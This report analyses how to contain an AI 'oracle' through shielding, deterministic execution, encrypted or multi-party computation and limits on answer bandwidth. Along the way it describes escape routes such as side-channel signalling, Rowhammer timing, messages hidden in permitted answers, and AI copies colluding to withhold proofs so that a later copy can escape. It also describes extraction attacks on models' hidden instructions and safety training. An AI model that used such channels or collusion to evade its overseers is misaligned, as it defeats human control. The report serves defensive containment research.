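An oracle's operators own the building and choose the hardware, so the room contains no ultrasonic transducers, concealed antennas or spare optical fibres unless someone tampered with a component before delivery. This removes many of the fastest channels in MIRI's survey. On a power line, a hidden modem could send millions of bits per second, whereas software that could only vary the processor's load reached 1,000 bits per second in an experiment. Radio is an exception, because memory chips have sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete without added hardware.

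An oracle's operators could also use stricter measures than a commercial data centre can. MIRI's enclosures have to stop neighbouring racks from communicating with each other while letting the data centre keep serving its customers. An oracle could sit alone in a room, far from any likely receiver, and run more slowly than commercial customers would accept.

Deterrence may not work on an oracle, however. A government caught cheating could lose an agreement that it values, but an oracle that resets after every session might have nothing comparable to lose, or its aims might make even a small chance of success worth any risk. Operators who detected a leak could still switch the machine off, but they could not recall a message that had already left. They would have to rely on barriers and noise, which work whether or not the oracle can be deterred.

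MIRI's tolerated rate is also far too high for many oracles. At 5,000 bits per second, an oracle could leak a 256-bit key in about a twentieth of a second and some 158 billion bits in a year. Holding the leak to one bit per second would require cutting the signal or raising the noise by a factor of 5,000, roughly another 37 decibels (own calculation). At that level the operators could no longer ignore the channels that MIRI sets aside as too slow to matter, such as heat and low-frequency magnetic fields. In one experiment that MIRI cites, software on a computer inside a Faraday cage sent 40 bits per second to a magnetic sensor 1.5 metres away. That rate is harmless if the concern is secret training, but it would leak the same key in about six seconds.

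If time were short, MIRI would first deal with the fast channels that need no hidden hardware, especially radio emissions from standard components and signals on power lines. The same priorities make sense for an oracle, which has only standard components to work with.

### Signals out and signals in

Shielding limits the information that gets out. *Side-channels: input versus output* (2022), a short online post, argues that keeping information from getting in is much easier, and that operators can do this even if signals still escape.

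The argument depends on the fact that someone outside a computer can use any physical instrument, such as a microphone, a magnetic sensor or an accurate clock, to learn what the computer is doing, while the program inside has no instruments. The program is a mathematical function that turns inputs into results. If the computer evaluates it correctly, the results will be the same in a desert or a submarine, so the program can't detect where it is running.

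Let X be everything the operators give the program, S its internal state at some later moment, and W any fact about the outside world. If the computation is deterministic, X fixes S, so the conditional entropy H(S|X) is 0. The information S contains about W beyond what is already in X is at most H(S|X), so it is also zero. Computer security has a similar concept called noninterference. Process A does not interfere with process B if deleting all of A's inputs would leave B's outputs unchanged. Here the outside world must not interfere with the oracle, except through the questions and data that operators supply.

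The post sets two conditions. First, the program must run on error-correcting memory without a clock, network access or random numbers, and the operators must remove any other source of nondeterminism. Second, the training data should be equally likely in a universe where atoms followed different laws and the builders of AI were octopuses made of organosilicon. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this test, and simulations of rigid objects with random shapes come close. Large collections of web text and videos fail it badly. The author did not think either condition would be met by default.

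Blockchains show that strict determinism is practical for some software, because thousands of computers must run the same smart contract and agree on the result. AI hardware is harder to control because thousands of processor cores work at once, and the order in which they finish can vary. The author replies that programmers can fix the order in which results are combined, though some cores would have to wait, and claims that with careful engineering this would not be noticeably slower than the best current methods.

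Commenters on the post raised several objections, including one about rounding errors. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A program that sums a long list could therefore infer how the machine divides the work among its cores. Other details of number formats reveal a few more bits of information, and together these clues might help the program guess which processor it is running on and which attack would work.

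The author thinks many of these conventions are natural enough for alien engineers to have chosen too, and would filter out the more arbitrary ones. Neither side knows how much a program could infer. But rounding does not invalidate the entropy argument, since the machine's arithmetic is part of what the operators give the program and so belongs in X. The arithmetic reveals a fixed set of facts about the computer's design, and running the program for longer adds no outside information.

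Another objection was that a program without a clock might improvise one. Spectre, a family of attacks made public in 2018, lets confined code infer data that it has no permission to read, typically by timing its own memory accesses. The author answered that such attacks need a nondeterministic function, and that a sandbox can leave out all such functions. A commenter suggested using Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in the next row. The program could place an instruction between accesses and count how many accesses it took to flip a bit, then use the count to estimate how long the instruction lasted. The commenter did not claim that this trick would work, but it shows that the author's argument requires hardware that computes correctly even when a program is trying to make it fail.

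Hardware also fails by chance, because cosmic rays flip bits in memory and heat causes other errors. The author cites a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours. At those rates, such a run would have between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults, so it would probably have none. A run a hundred times as large might have several (own calculation). But a bit flipped by a cosmic ray carries no information about biology or human psychology. The author grants that no engineering is perfect, yet would "bet the farm" that a narrow AI could not learn virology this way if its developers took decent care.

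An oracle could learn little about its surroundings from chance errors, but it could learn more from repeatable faults that a program can provoke. Operators could look for both by running the same computation on two machines in different places and comparing their internal states. If information from the surroundings had changed one run, the states would probably differ. The comparison would miss a flaw that affected both machines identically, but the oracle could learn from such a flaw only about something the machines had in common.

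For a useful oracle, the condition on training data is the harder one to meet. An oracle that answers questions about medicine needs training data on chemistry and human biology, and scientific papers also reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them. Determinism only ensures that the oracle gets no more information than its operators have given it. It does not keep out an accomplice with physical access, who could attach electrodes to the memory and write messages into it.

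Making the oracle deterministic would close the inward path and make outward signalling harder. The oracle could not receive acknowledgements, detect when its surroundings were quiet, or test whether a new way of transmitting worked. It would have to design its signal from what it already knew about the room. A well-informed oracle might still manage this by using a highly redundant code. Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, one whose noise is independent of earlier signals. Operators of a deterministic oracle therefore still have to calculate the outward leak as if the oracle knew its channel perfectly.

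## The case for encrypting the whole computation

Walls and jammers weaken the signals that leave an oracle's room. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano, a cryptographer who later became a leading AI safety researcher, suggested making the signals meaningless instead by encrypting the AI itself. He proposed this because he found it "honestly hard to say what a superintelligence could do" with a computer's radiation and heat. The machine running the AI would handle only encrypted numbers, so an outsider who picked up its radiation would learn nothing beyond those numbers.

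### Computing on encrypted numbers

Computers normally decrypt data before working on them. Leroy (2025) points out in a lecture at the Collège de France that the data can leak while the computation runs. Homomorphic encryption lets the computer work on the data without decrypting them. Kun explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about FHE* that the idea is to design a code in which adding or multiplying two encrypted values gives an encryption of the sum or product of the original values.

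Suppose that the secret key is the odd number 101. To encrypt a bit, its owner picks a random multiple of 101, adds a small random even number, and then adds the bit. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (a 1) or even (a 0). One bit with the value 1 might become 707 + 4 + 1 = 712, and another might become 505 + 6 + 1 = 512. Somebody without the key can still calculate with these numbers (own example):

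| Calculation | Number the computer sees | Remainder | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 712 | 5 | 1 |
| Second bit | 512 | 7 | 1 |
| Sum | 1,224 | 12 | 0 |
| Product | 364,544 | 35 | 1 |
| Product times first bit | 259,555,328 | 74 | 0 (wrong) |

Addition produces a 1 if the two bits differ, and multiplication produces a 1 if both bits are 1. These two operations and the constant 1 are enough to build any digital circuit, so a computer can run any program this way if the program's size and number of steps are fixed in advance. Anyone could guess a key as small as 101, but the example is a small version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010, which uses enormous numbers.

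The last row of the table is wrong because the remainders grow with each multiplication. The true value there is 5 × 35 = 175, which is more than 101, so dividing by 101 leaves 74. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a remedy called bootstrapping. The computer refreshes an encrypted number by running the decryption procedure on it under encryption, with an encrypted copy of the key. According to *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (Newman, 2018), this needs an extra assumption called circular security, roughly that handing out a key encrypted under itself is safe.

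Newman defines a homomorphic scheme by four procedures. One generates the keys, one encrypts (Enc), one decrypts (Dec), and one evaluates a circuit C on encrypted data (Eval). For every message m they must satisfy

Dec(Eval(C, Enc(m))) = C(m)

Only Dec uses the secret key.

### Christiano's box

Christiano imagined asking an untrustworthy AI to design a trustworthy successor. The same procedure works for an oracle if a program can check its answer:

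1. The operators generate the keys on a separate machine and encrypt the oracle's program together with the question.
2. The main computer receives the encrypted program and the public keys, but never the secret key. It runs the program and produces an encrypted answer.
3. The operators delete the oracle.
4. The main computer tests the answer, still under encryption. The result is a single encrypted bit that means pass or fail.
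5. The holders of the secret key decrypt that bit. If the answer failed, they destroy it unread. If it passed, they decrypt it.

The security argument uses the standard definition of a secure code, under which no feasible computation can distinguish an encryption of one message, m₀, from an encryption of another, m₁. *Rate-1 Quantum Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chardouvelis, Döttling and Malavolta, 2021) writes this as Enc(m₀) ≈ Enc(m₁).

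Suppose an outside party can listen to the computer's radiation and tell, with probability ½ + ε, whether it is running the oracle or a harmless program of the same length. A codebreaker given an encrypted copy of one of these programs, without knowing which, could load it into an identical computer, run it for the same number of steps, let the outside party listen, and copy the guess. The codebreaker would also be right with probability ½ + ε, without the secret key, which breaks the encryption unless ε is negligibly small. So if nobody can break the encryption, nobody can tell from the radiation whether the computer is running a superintelligence or something harmless.

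The argument for encrypting the whole computation holds however capable the oracle is, so it answers the pessimists' claim that a capable system will find ways to leak information that its builders missed. The computer performs the same operations in the same order whatever the program computes, on numbers that look random to anyone without the key. An oracle that could make the hardware emit a recognizable signal, or even malfunction, would give someone a way to break the encryption.

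A commenter on the post suggested that an AI that knew the public key could get around this by encrypting different data until the result formed a recognizable pattern. Christiano answered that homomorphic encryption mixes random numbers into each encryption, like the random multiples of 101 in the example. If these numbers stay secret, the AI can't predict what its own data look like from outside.

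Encrypting the computation ensures only that nobody can extract its content with a feasible amount of computing. Unlike a leakage budget, it doesn't limit how much information escapes. The radiation might reveal every encrypted number in the machine. In terms of mutual information, everything may then have leaked, because an outside party with unlimited computing power could work out the program from those numbers.

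### What stays visible

Encryption hides the content of the radiation and the power draw, but not the answer the operators release. If several answers would pass the test, the oracle can convey information by choosing among them. The program's length is also visible, as is its running time if the computer stops when the program finishes. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) addresses the last two by padding the program to a generous fixed size, running it for a generous fixed time, and keeping the answer in a register until the end.

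Encryption makes ordinary software do a lot of wasted work. A normal program goes straight to the memory location it needs, but an encrypted one has to touch every location to hide which one it needs. One of the commenters in 2010 estimated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would run at least 500 million times slower for this reason alone. Neural networks are better suited to encryption because they perform mostly the same multiplications whatever the input. But some large models save work by sending each word through only a few of their many subnetworks, and an encrypted version would have to run them all. *SoK* (Xue, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unclear whether existing methods could support everything that AI systems do, such as the sorting involved in looking up documents.

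Another commenter worried that operators might conclude, without any message from the AI, that it could create humanlike minds inside the box and torture them until it was released. Encryption cannot stop people from drawing that conclusion. Christiano thought running an AI in his box was no more dangerous than having its code.

### Where the secret key is exposed

The computer that decrypts the result holds the secret key, and it emits radiation like any other computer. Radiation from a cipher machine has leaked messages before. During the Second World War, the US military used Bell Telephone's 131-B2 cipher machine with one-time pads, which are mathematically unbreakable when used properly. In 1943 a Bell researcher noticed spikes on an oscilloscope across the laboratory whenever the machine was working, and found that they revealed the unencrypted message.

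Christiano raised this problem himself. He thought a quantum computer could probably perform the steps that involve the key without leaking anything. He also suggested destroying the key and keeping a restricted one that could decrypt only approved outputs, but conceded this was probably impossible on ordinary computers.

A simpler defence is to shield the decrypting computer. The main computer may run a superintelligence for months, but the decrypting computer runs a short, known program for a moment, so engineers can test it thoroughly and keep it far from any receiver. They would still have to shield it well, because an outsider who had recorded the main computer's radiation could use a stolen key to decrypt the recordings years later.

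### If the mathematics fails

Nobody has proved that homomorphic encryption is secure. Such a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Existing schemes rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newman reports that experts expect these problems to be hard even for quantum computers, but a superintelligence might find an efficient way to solve them.

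Christiano said he didn't trust the guarantees "all that much", but he thought there was a significant chance that they were completely sound. If they weren't, he thought, the operators would have lost only a little time. That is true if they would have run the AI anyway. But if they run it only because they trust the box, a false guarantee could be catastrophic.

The confined oracle would also have trouble exploiting a flaw in the mathematics. It might discover a fast way to break lattice-based encryption, but it can't see its own encrypted data and doesn't know the random numbers used to encrypt it. Someone outside could use the discovery more easily, by applying it to recordings of the radiation. The encryption therefore has to withstand anyone who may obtain those recordings, including later AIs.

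Implementations can fail even if the mathematics is sound. Pelissier's *New Key-Recovery Attacks Against FHE* describes practical attacks that recover the secret key from several established software libraries if the attacker has slightly more power than the usual security definition allows. Typically, the attacker sees some decrypted results, which an oracle's operators reveal whenever they publish an answer. Releasing only short, rounded answers would give an attacker less information.

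### What the test can check

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the test would be harder to build than the box. He thought it very unlikely that people could prove that an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence was friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly AI themselves. The proof methods he had in mind would keep an AI's good aims intact while it modified itself, and certifying a finished design from an enemy would take much stronger ones.

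Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point. He replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the superintelligence could be made to supply the proof. People would still need a precise definition of friendliness, and he granted that this might be as hard as the original problem.

Narrower questions need simpler tests. Christiano's example is a search for a short program that correctly predicts some physical data. The tester only has to measure the program's length and compare its predictions with the data. Another commenter asked what would stop the AI from corrupting the tester. Christiano replied that the AI would be gone by then, leaving only a string of bits of an agreed length, and that the tester could be simple enough for people to prove how it behaves on any such string.

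In a sequel, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), he compared the arrangement to a hostile genie in a bottle whose words all pass through a filter. The filter can use only what is inside the encrypted computation. It could check a proof or the factors of a large number, but not whether a drug cures cancer, because that takes an experiment.

### What it costs

In 2010 Christiano guessed that encryption would make a program run "a couple billion times slower", even on dedicated hardware, and that clever people might eventually reduce the slowdown to a factor of about a hundred. Researchers have since measured the slowdown for real language models.

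*Cerium* (2025) presents a system that runs Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Producing the first token of the reply took 241 seconds on one Nvidia B200 chip, about 12,000 times longer than the 0.02 seconds it takes without encryption (own calculation). Eight chips cut the time to 43 seconds, and *TurboFHE* (2026) reports a further speedup of up to 1.24 times on eight chips. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports that a single H100, an older chip, can run all 32 layers of the model.

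Longer answers take more time because the model has to run again for every token. *MOAI* (2026) lists how long the operations in each layer of the same model take for one token. They add up to about 24 seconds per layer, or 13 minutes for the whole model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 2.7 hours of chip time per token, and a 1,000-token answer would take 112 days on one chip (own calculation). Using more chips would shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation.

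A low-bandwidth oracle could need much less computation. In Yampolskiy's example, the AI picks one of two cancer treatments and can answer with a single token. At *Cerium*'s speed, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 50 minutes on one B200 for a short question, if its data fitted in memory (own calculation). This advantage disappears if the model has to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it chooses.

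Most of these systems also need the secret key more often than Christiano's scheme allows. They send each new token back to the customer, who decrypts it and returns it encrypted. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) avoids this by choosing every token under encryption. Its bootstrap schedule is also known before the run starts, so the number of bootstraps reveals nothing about the text. But the method was tested on GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, which took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each token after that. At this rate, a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours (own calculation).

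The Llama figures also exclude the extra computation needed to encrypt the model. Such systems are designed for companies that run their own models and customers who want to hide their prompts. The large matrix products in *MOAI* multiply encrypted data by unencrypted weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For an oracle, this provides only part of Christiano's guarantee. The radiation could not reveal the question or anything the oracle computed from it, so the oracle couldn't send a signal that depended on the question. But the radiation might reveal the weights, including any message encoded in them during training.

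Encrypting a model's weights would greatly increase the memory they take up. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), an encrypted block holds 32,768 values and consists of two lists of 65,536 coefficients, with each coefficient up to 1,763 bits long. Each value therefore takes up about 880 bytes. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model would fill 7 terabytes, or the memory of 88 H100 chips, compared with 8 gigabytes unencrypted at one byte per weight (own calculation). Smaller coefficients would reduce this at some stages. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) calls memory a major bottleneck for most encrypted neural networks.

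*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) argues for giving up on the idea because of the slowdown. Its author estimates a slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, a range that includes *Cerium*'s figure, and wants to encrypt an AI's training and safety testing as well as its use. At 12,000 times the normal cost, a $100 million training run would cost $1.2 trillion (own calculation). The author thinks specialized chips might eventually reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times, but that no company under competitive pressure would accept even a factor of 10.

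The objection is convincing for training, though one of its estimates is far too pessimistic. In that estimate, the computation required doubles with every sequential step. Llama-3-8B has well over a hundred such steps, so under that formula no computer could finish the run that *Cerium* completed in 43 seconds. With bootstrapping, the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The objection is also weaker if operators encrypt only the use of an existing oracle, although this does not prevent leaks during its training.

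The author also warns that whoever holds the secret key would decide whether the world gets a superintelligence, and proposes splitting the key so that several countries or institutions must agree before anyone can decrypt. In an earlier version of the post, *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI*, the author considered such strict precautions probably unnecessary for an AI no more capable than an average person.

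Christiano later became less enthusiastic. In a comment on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, he wrote that he had mostly been amused by the idea of using encryption to protect people from the data, and that general investment in security or cryptography would probably do more good than a prize for making homomorphic encryption practical.

### Boxes that need no unproven assumption

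*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) announced a project to remove both the reliance on unproven mathematics and most of the slowdown. It relied on a scheme for quantum computers from *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (Liang, 2014), which was supposed to hide a program even from an attacker with unlimited computing power while making it at most three times slower. The post still estimated a probability of about 95 per cent that a superintelligence would find a flaw in the finished box, even if thousands of cryptographers approved it.

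*Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme* describes a flaw in Liang's scheme, using an operation that flips one bit only if another bit, the control, is 1. The encrypted data changed only when the flip took place, so anyone watching the data could read the control bit. Similarly, if a program repeated itself every two steps on one input and every three on another, the encrypted data would repeat at the same intervals and reveal which input the program had been given.

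Newman had already shown that such schemes face a severe limit. If a quantum scheme can evaluate every function of n bits, and an attacker with unlimited computing power can barely tell its encryptions apart, then the parties must exchange at least

2ⁿ(1 − H(ε))

quantum bits, where ε is the most by which any two encryptions differ and H(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability ε. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10²⁹ (own calculation). The result leaves room for schemes that handle only circuits up to a fixed size. On ordinary computers, perfect secrecy is impossible for homomorphic encryption.

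In July 2026 the same author proposed another way to avoid unproven assumptions. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s that divides the program among at least three computers. To share the number 7, the operators draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 4. Three computers each receive the line's height at one point, 1, 2 or 3. These heights are 11, 15 and 19. One height is compatible with any secret, but two determine the line and so reveal the 7. Real systems use a finite set of numbers so that every value is equally likely. To add two secrets, each computer adds its own two heights. Multiplying the heights instead gives points on a parabola, so the computers have to exchange masked messages to get back to a line.

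The author used this method to run the Game of Life, a grid of cells that can in principle carry out any computation, and found it only three times slower than an unprotected version. Encryption slows neural networks far more. *FESC* (2026) cites PUMA, a multi-party system whose paper's title describes secure inference of the similarly sized LLaMA-7B "in five minutes". That is faster than the 13 minutes per token from *MOAI*, but of the same order.

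Distance slows the method further, because the computers have to keep exchanging messages. In *EncFormer* (2026), which combines the two techniques, a step that converts data from one to the other took 0.17 seconds on a local network and 2 seconds on the slowest long-distance network. But the computers need to be far apart, because anyone who learns what two of them hold can reconstruct the program. The 2026 post recommends placing them at least a kilometre apart, each in its own Faraday cage and secure facility.

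The computers should not share an electricity meter either. In a simpler case, two computers hold one secret bit between them, with equal shares for a 0 and unequal shares for a 1, and each draws an extra watt while it handles a 1. Each computer's power use looks random on its own, but together they draw an extra 0 or 2 watts when the secret is 0 and exactly 1 watt when it is 1, so anyone who can read the shared meter learns the secret (own example). With homomorphic encryption, an outside party can record everything the main computer emits and still learn nothing useful. With three computers, the operators have to keep the emissions of at least two of them from reaching the same listener, which requires the shielding and filters that Christiano had hoped to make unnecessary.

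## How much the permitted answers can carry

Walls, jammers and encryption don't block the permitted answers, because the operators want to read them. The answers are also the channel whose capacity is easiest to measure. Engineers have to estimate the capacity of a radio leak from signal and noise levels, but anyone can count how many different answers an oracle can give.

### Counting the answers

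Suppose that an oracle picks each of its answers from a list of k options. There are k possibilities for the first answer, k × k for the first two together, and kⁿ for a series of n. As with Lampson's bill, the most that the whole series can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, or

log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k

bits. This holds whatever code the oracle uses, and even when the operators choose each question in the light of earlier answers, because the series can still continue in only k ways at each step.

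| Form of each answer | Options | Bits per answer | Total for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 125 bytes |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 | 198 bytes |
| Probability to the nearest 10 per cent | 11 | 3.46 | 432 bytes |
| Probability to three figures | 1,000 | 9.97 | 1,246 bytes |
| Text of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | 16,610 | 2.1 megabytes |

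By this report's own calculation, a thousand three-way answers can carry 1,585 bits, about as much as two or three sentences of ordinary text. A page of free text can carry ten times as much.

Operators have to count every option the oracle has. If an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" can also stay silent, it has three options, and the most it can convey each time rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. Delays and varying answer lengths add more options if the operators let them through.

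An honest oracle usually conveys less information than the limit allows because some answers are more likely than others, but an oracle trying to send a message does not have to give each answer as often as an honest one would.

### Splitting a hard question

Short answers limit an oracle only if the operators also limit the number of questions. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one object among 2²⁰, or about a million. In the same way, operators could reproduce a 3,000-character page exactly, at 8 bits per character, by asking "Is the next bit a 1?" 24,000 times (own example). They would then have the page that the ban on long answers was meant to keep from them, though no single answer would look dangerous.

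The questions operators most want to ask, such as how to design a drug, seldom have one-word answers, so operators have a strong motive to split them into thousands of easy ones. They can do this without breaking any rule about answer length. A leakage budget prevents it by limiting the total information across all answers. An oracle with a lifetime budget of 1,585 bits uses it up after 1,000 three-way answers, however the operators divide their questions.

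### Secrets that come out a little at a time

The same arithmetic applies when a questioner tries to extract a secret from a system that isn't trying to leak it. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, worked out how many queries this takes. Let T be the secret and Z everything the system shows in reply to one query. The mutual information I(Z;T), or I for short, is the number of bits each query leaks. To learn the secret with a probability of error no greater than ε, they write, an attacker needs at least

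log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. At 0.1 bits per query and an error of 1 per cent, this is 67 queries (own calculation). Halving the leak doubles the number. The reasoning is that N queries can reveal no more than N × I bits, even if the attacker adapts each query to the previous replies.

The researchers tested the formula on seven language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract a developer's hidden instructions, get past a model's safety training, or recover articles that the researchers had made a model forget. When the attacker saw only the model's answers, the attacks needed about a thousand queries to succeed. They needed about a hundred when the attacker also saw the logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible next token, and a few dozen when the model showed its reasoning.

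If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, a plot of one against the other on logarithmic scales should be a line with a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted to the replies, the seven models' average slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97. One of DeepSeek-R1's results differed from −1 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.039), although the paper's text describes all seven models as consistent with the theory. Attacks that merely rephrased a fixed set of requests made little use of what leaked, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Making the models' wording less random reduced the leak and raised the number of queries.

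These figures depend on estimates of I, which the researchers obtained by training a small language model to predict success from the replies. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' university, calls the estimates conservative approximations and notes that token-level signals miss leaks through response time.

The formula also overstates the safe number of queries when the secret is a plain yes or no. At 0.53 bits per reply, the figure calculated earlier for a reader who is right 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives a minimum of 13 queries for an error of 1 per cent. But five independent replies and a majority vote are wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time (own calculation). Operators who relied on the formula would allow too many questions. For a secret with V possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the limit

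N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1) / I

which avoids the problem. A yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit, so someone who wanted a 256-bit key from an oracle, with a 1 per cent chance of error, would need at least 253 such answers (own calculation). For an oracle, the experiments are a good reason to withhold the reasoning and the logits and release only the answer itself. Operators who want to inspect the reasoning have to count it among the permitted answers.

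### Room to choose

An oracle can hide a message only in answers that the operators will accept. If a question has only one correct answer and the operators can check it, the oracle can't vary the answer to encode a message. If m answers are equally good, the oracle can convey log₂ m bits by choosing among them.

When an oracle is asked to factor the product of two different primes, the correct answer leaves almost no room for a hidden message. The oracle could still send one bit by choosing which factor to write first, unless the operators require the smaller one first. Longer answers leave more room. A list of 20 names can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, enough to carry 61 bits, and requiring alphabetical order removes all 61 (own example). Forecasts can carry hidden information in their last digits. Operators who see a probability of 0.613 cannot tell whether 0.617 would have been less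 accurate, so they lose little by rounding both to 60 per cent.

If the operators can't check an answer at all, the oracle can also choose among the wrong ones, so it can use the full n log₂ k bits.

Christiano, who proposed the encrypted box, tried to remove the AI's choice of what to say even when the answer is as long as a mathematical proof. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* he points out that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, might also contain an encoded threat. His remedy was a filter that checks the proof and shows the operators only whether it is valid. A fresh copy of the AI handles each question, and the operators reward it for a valid proof and punish it otherwise. They ask the first copy for a proof one bit long, the next for a proof of two bits, and so on until a copy succeeds. Then they ask for a proof of that length beginning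 with 0, and go on to determine the bits one at a time.

If every copy does its best, the operators get the shortest proof the AI can find, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short. The procedure takes about two questions per bit, so a proof of 10 million bits would take about 20 million questions. By the counting limit, those answers could carry 20 million bits. But no copy chooses which proof comes out, so none of that capacity is available for a hidden message.

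Christiano also described a much faster version. It uses about 40 questions to find the length of a proof of up to a trillion bits, halving the range each time. The filter then adds random constraints, each of which about half of all possible proofs would satisfy, and uses another 40 or so questions to determine how many constraints leave just one proof. The last copy outputs that proof in full, so up to a trillion bits leave the box in one message without the AI having chosen any of them.

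Both versions fail if the copies withhold proofs. A copy can't fake a success, because the filter checks it, but it can pretend to have found nothing. If every copy did so whenever the filter tried a constraint, the filter would end up with no constraints, and the last copy could choose freely among all the valid proofs (own inference). Commenters argued that the copies could do this without communicating. Each could predict that the others would reason the same way, and all of them could withhold any proof that did not contain a message helping a later copy to escape. Christiano replied that an AI that cares most about its immediate reward would never accept punishment for the sake of a later copy. He later conceded in a note added to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

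The limit of n log₂ k depends only on the form of the answers, so it holds whether the oracle is hostile or helpful. A smaller figure based on the number of good answers is safe to rely on only if the oracle can't influence which questions and tests it will face.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. The paper also assumes, pessimistically, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible output would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Release would bring the oracle the highest possible reward, so an oracle that can say anything will choose that output.

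Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that the operators know or strongly believe to be safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the operators could estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only shorter messages. If K is 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 shorter messages, counting the empty one, so an answer can carry almost exactly 100 bits. Requiring every message to be 99 bits long would reduce this to 99 bits (own calculation).

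Armstrong and O'Rourke do not say how to calculate K. K depends on the readers as well as the message, since a short answer could mislead someone already inclined to believe it. The number of bits alone therefore does not show whether a short message can do serious harm.

The list protects the operators only if the oracle's reward is episodic, meaning that the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that tried to maximize its total reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across several answers, each safe to read alone.

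Using separate oracles can create the same danger. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle's 32 possible answers are safe, but nobody has established that the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations are. If one combination would lead the operators to release both oracles, each oracle can supply its half.

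Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split if the operators can verify the first half on its own. The operators run the first oracle, check its five bits, give it its reward and shut it down before starting the second. The first oracle's episode ends before the message is complete, so it gains nothing by contributing to a dangerous message. The best questions for such oracles therefore break down into parts that people can check one at a time. Many hard questions don't break down this way; for example, half the digits of an unknown code or half a chemical formula may be impossible to test without the rest.

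Even one short answer can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank the chosen company achieves. The best performer earns the oracle a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. If investors act on the answer, they push up the price of whichever company it names. With 500 companies on the list, the answer carries only 9 bits (own calculation), but those 9 bits can decide which company rises. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one.

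### Resetting between questions

Episodic reward removes the oracle's incentive to plan across questions. Resetting the oracle after each answer also erases its memory of earlier questions, leaving it only the read-only store.

Resetting the oracle between questions limits the leak about each question to at most log₂ k bits, because an oracle that retains no trace of the first question can't leak information about it in its second answer. If the oracle is deterministic, asking the same question again produces the same answer and reveals nothing new.

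Resetting the oracle does much less to protect stored secrets, because they are available again after every reset. The oracle can't remember which parts it has already sent, but it can use the wording of each question to choose which part to send. With a good code, 1,000 secret bits would take about 1,002 yes-or-no answers on average, compared with 1,000 for an oracle with a perfect memory (own calculation). The counting limit for stored secrets is therefore the same with or without resets.

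Operators can also accidentally undo a reset by putting earlier answers into later questions. In Christiano's procedure, a copy that has to find a proof beginning with 1001 can infer the four bits that earlier questions settled. A reset is complete only if the operators write their next question without using the last answer, which rules out most ways of splitting a hard problem.

### The counterfactual oracle

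Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design does not limit the length of the answers. It is meant to remove the oracle's reason for hiding anything in them by rewarding it only when nobody reads the answer.

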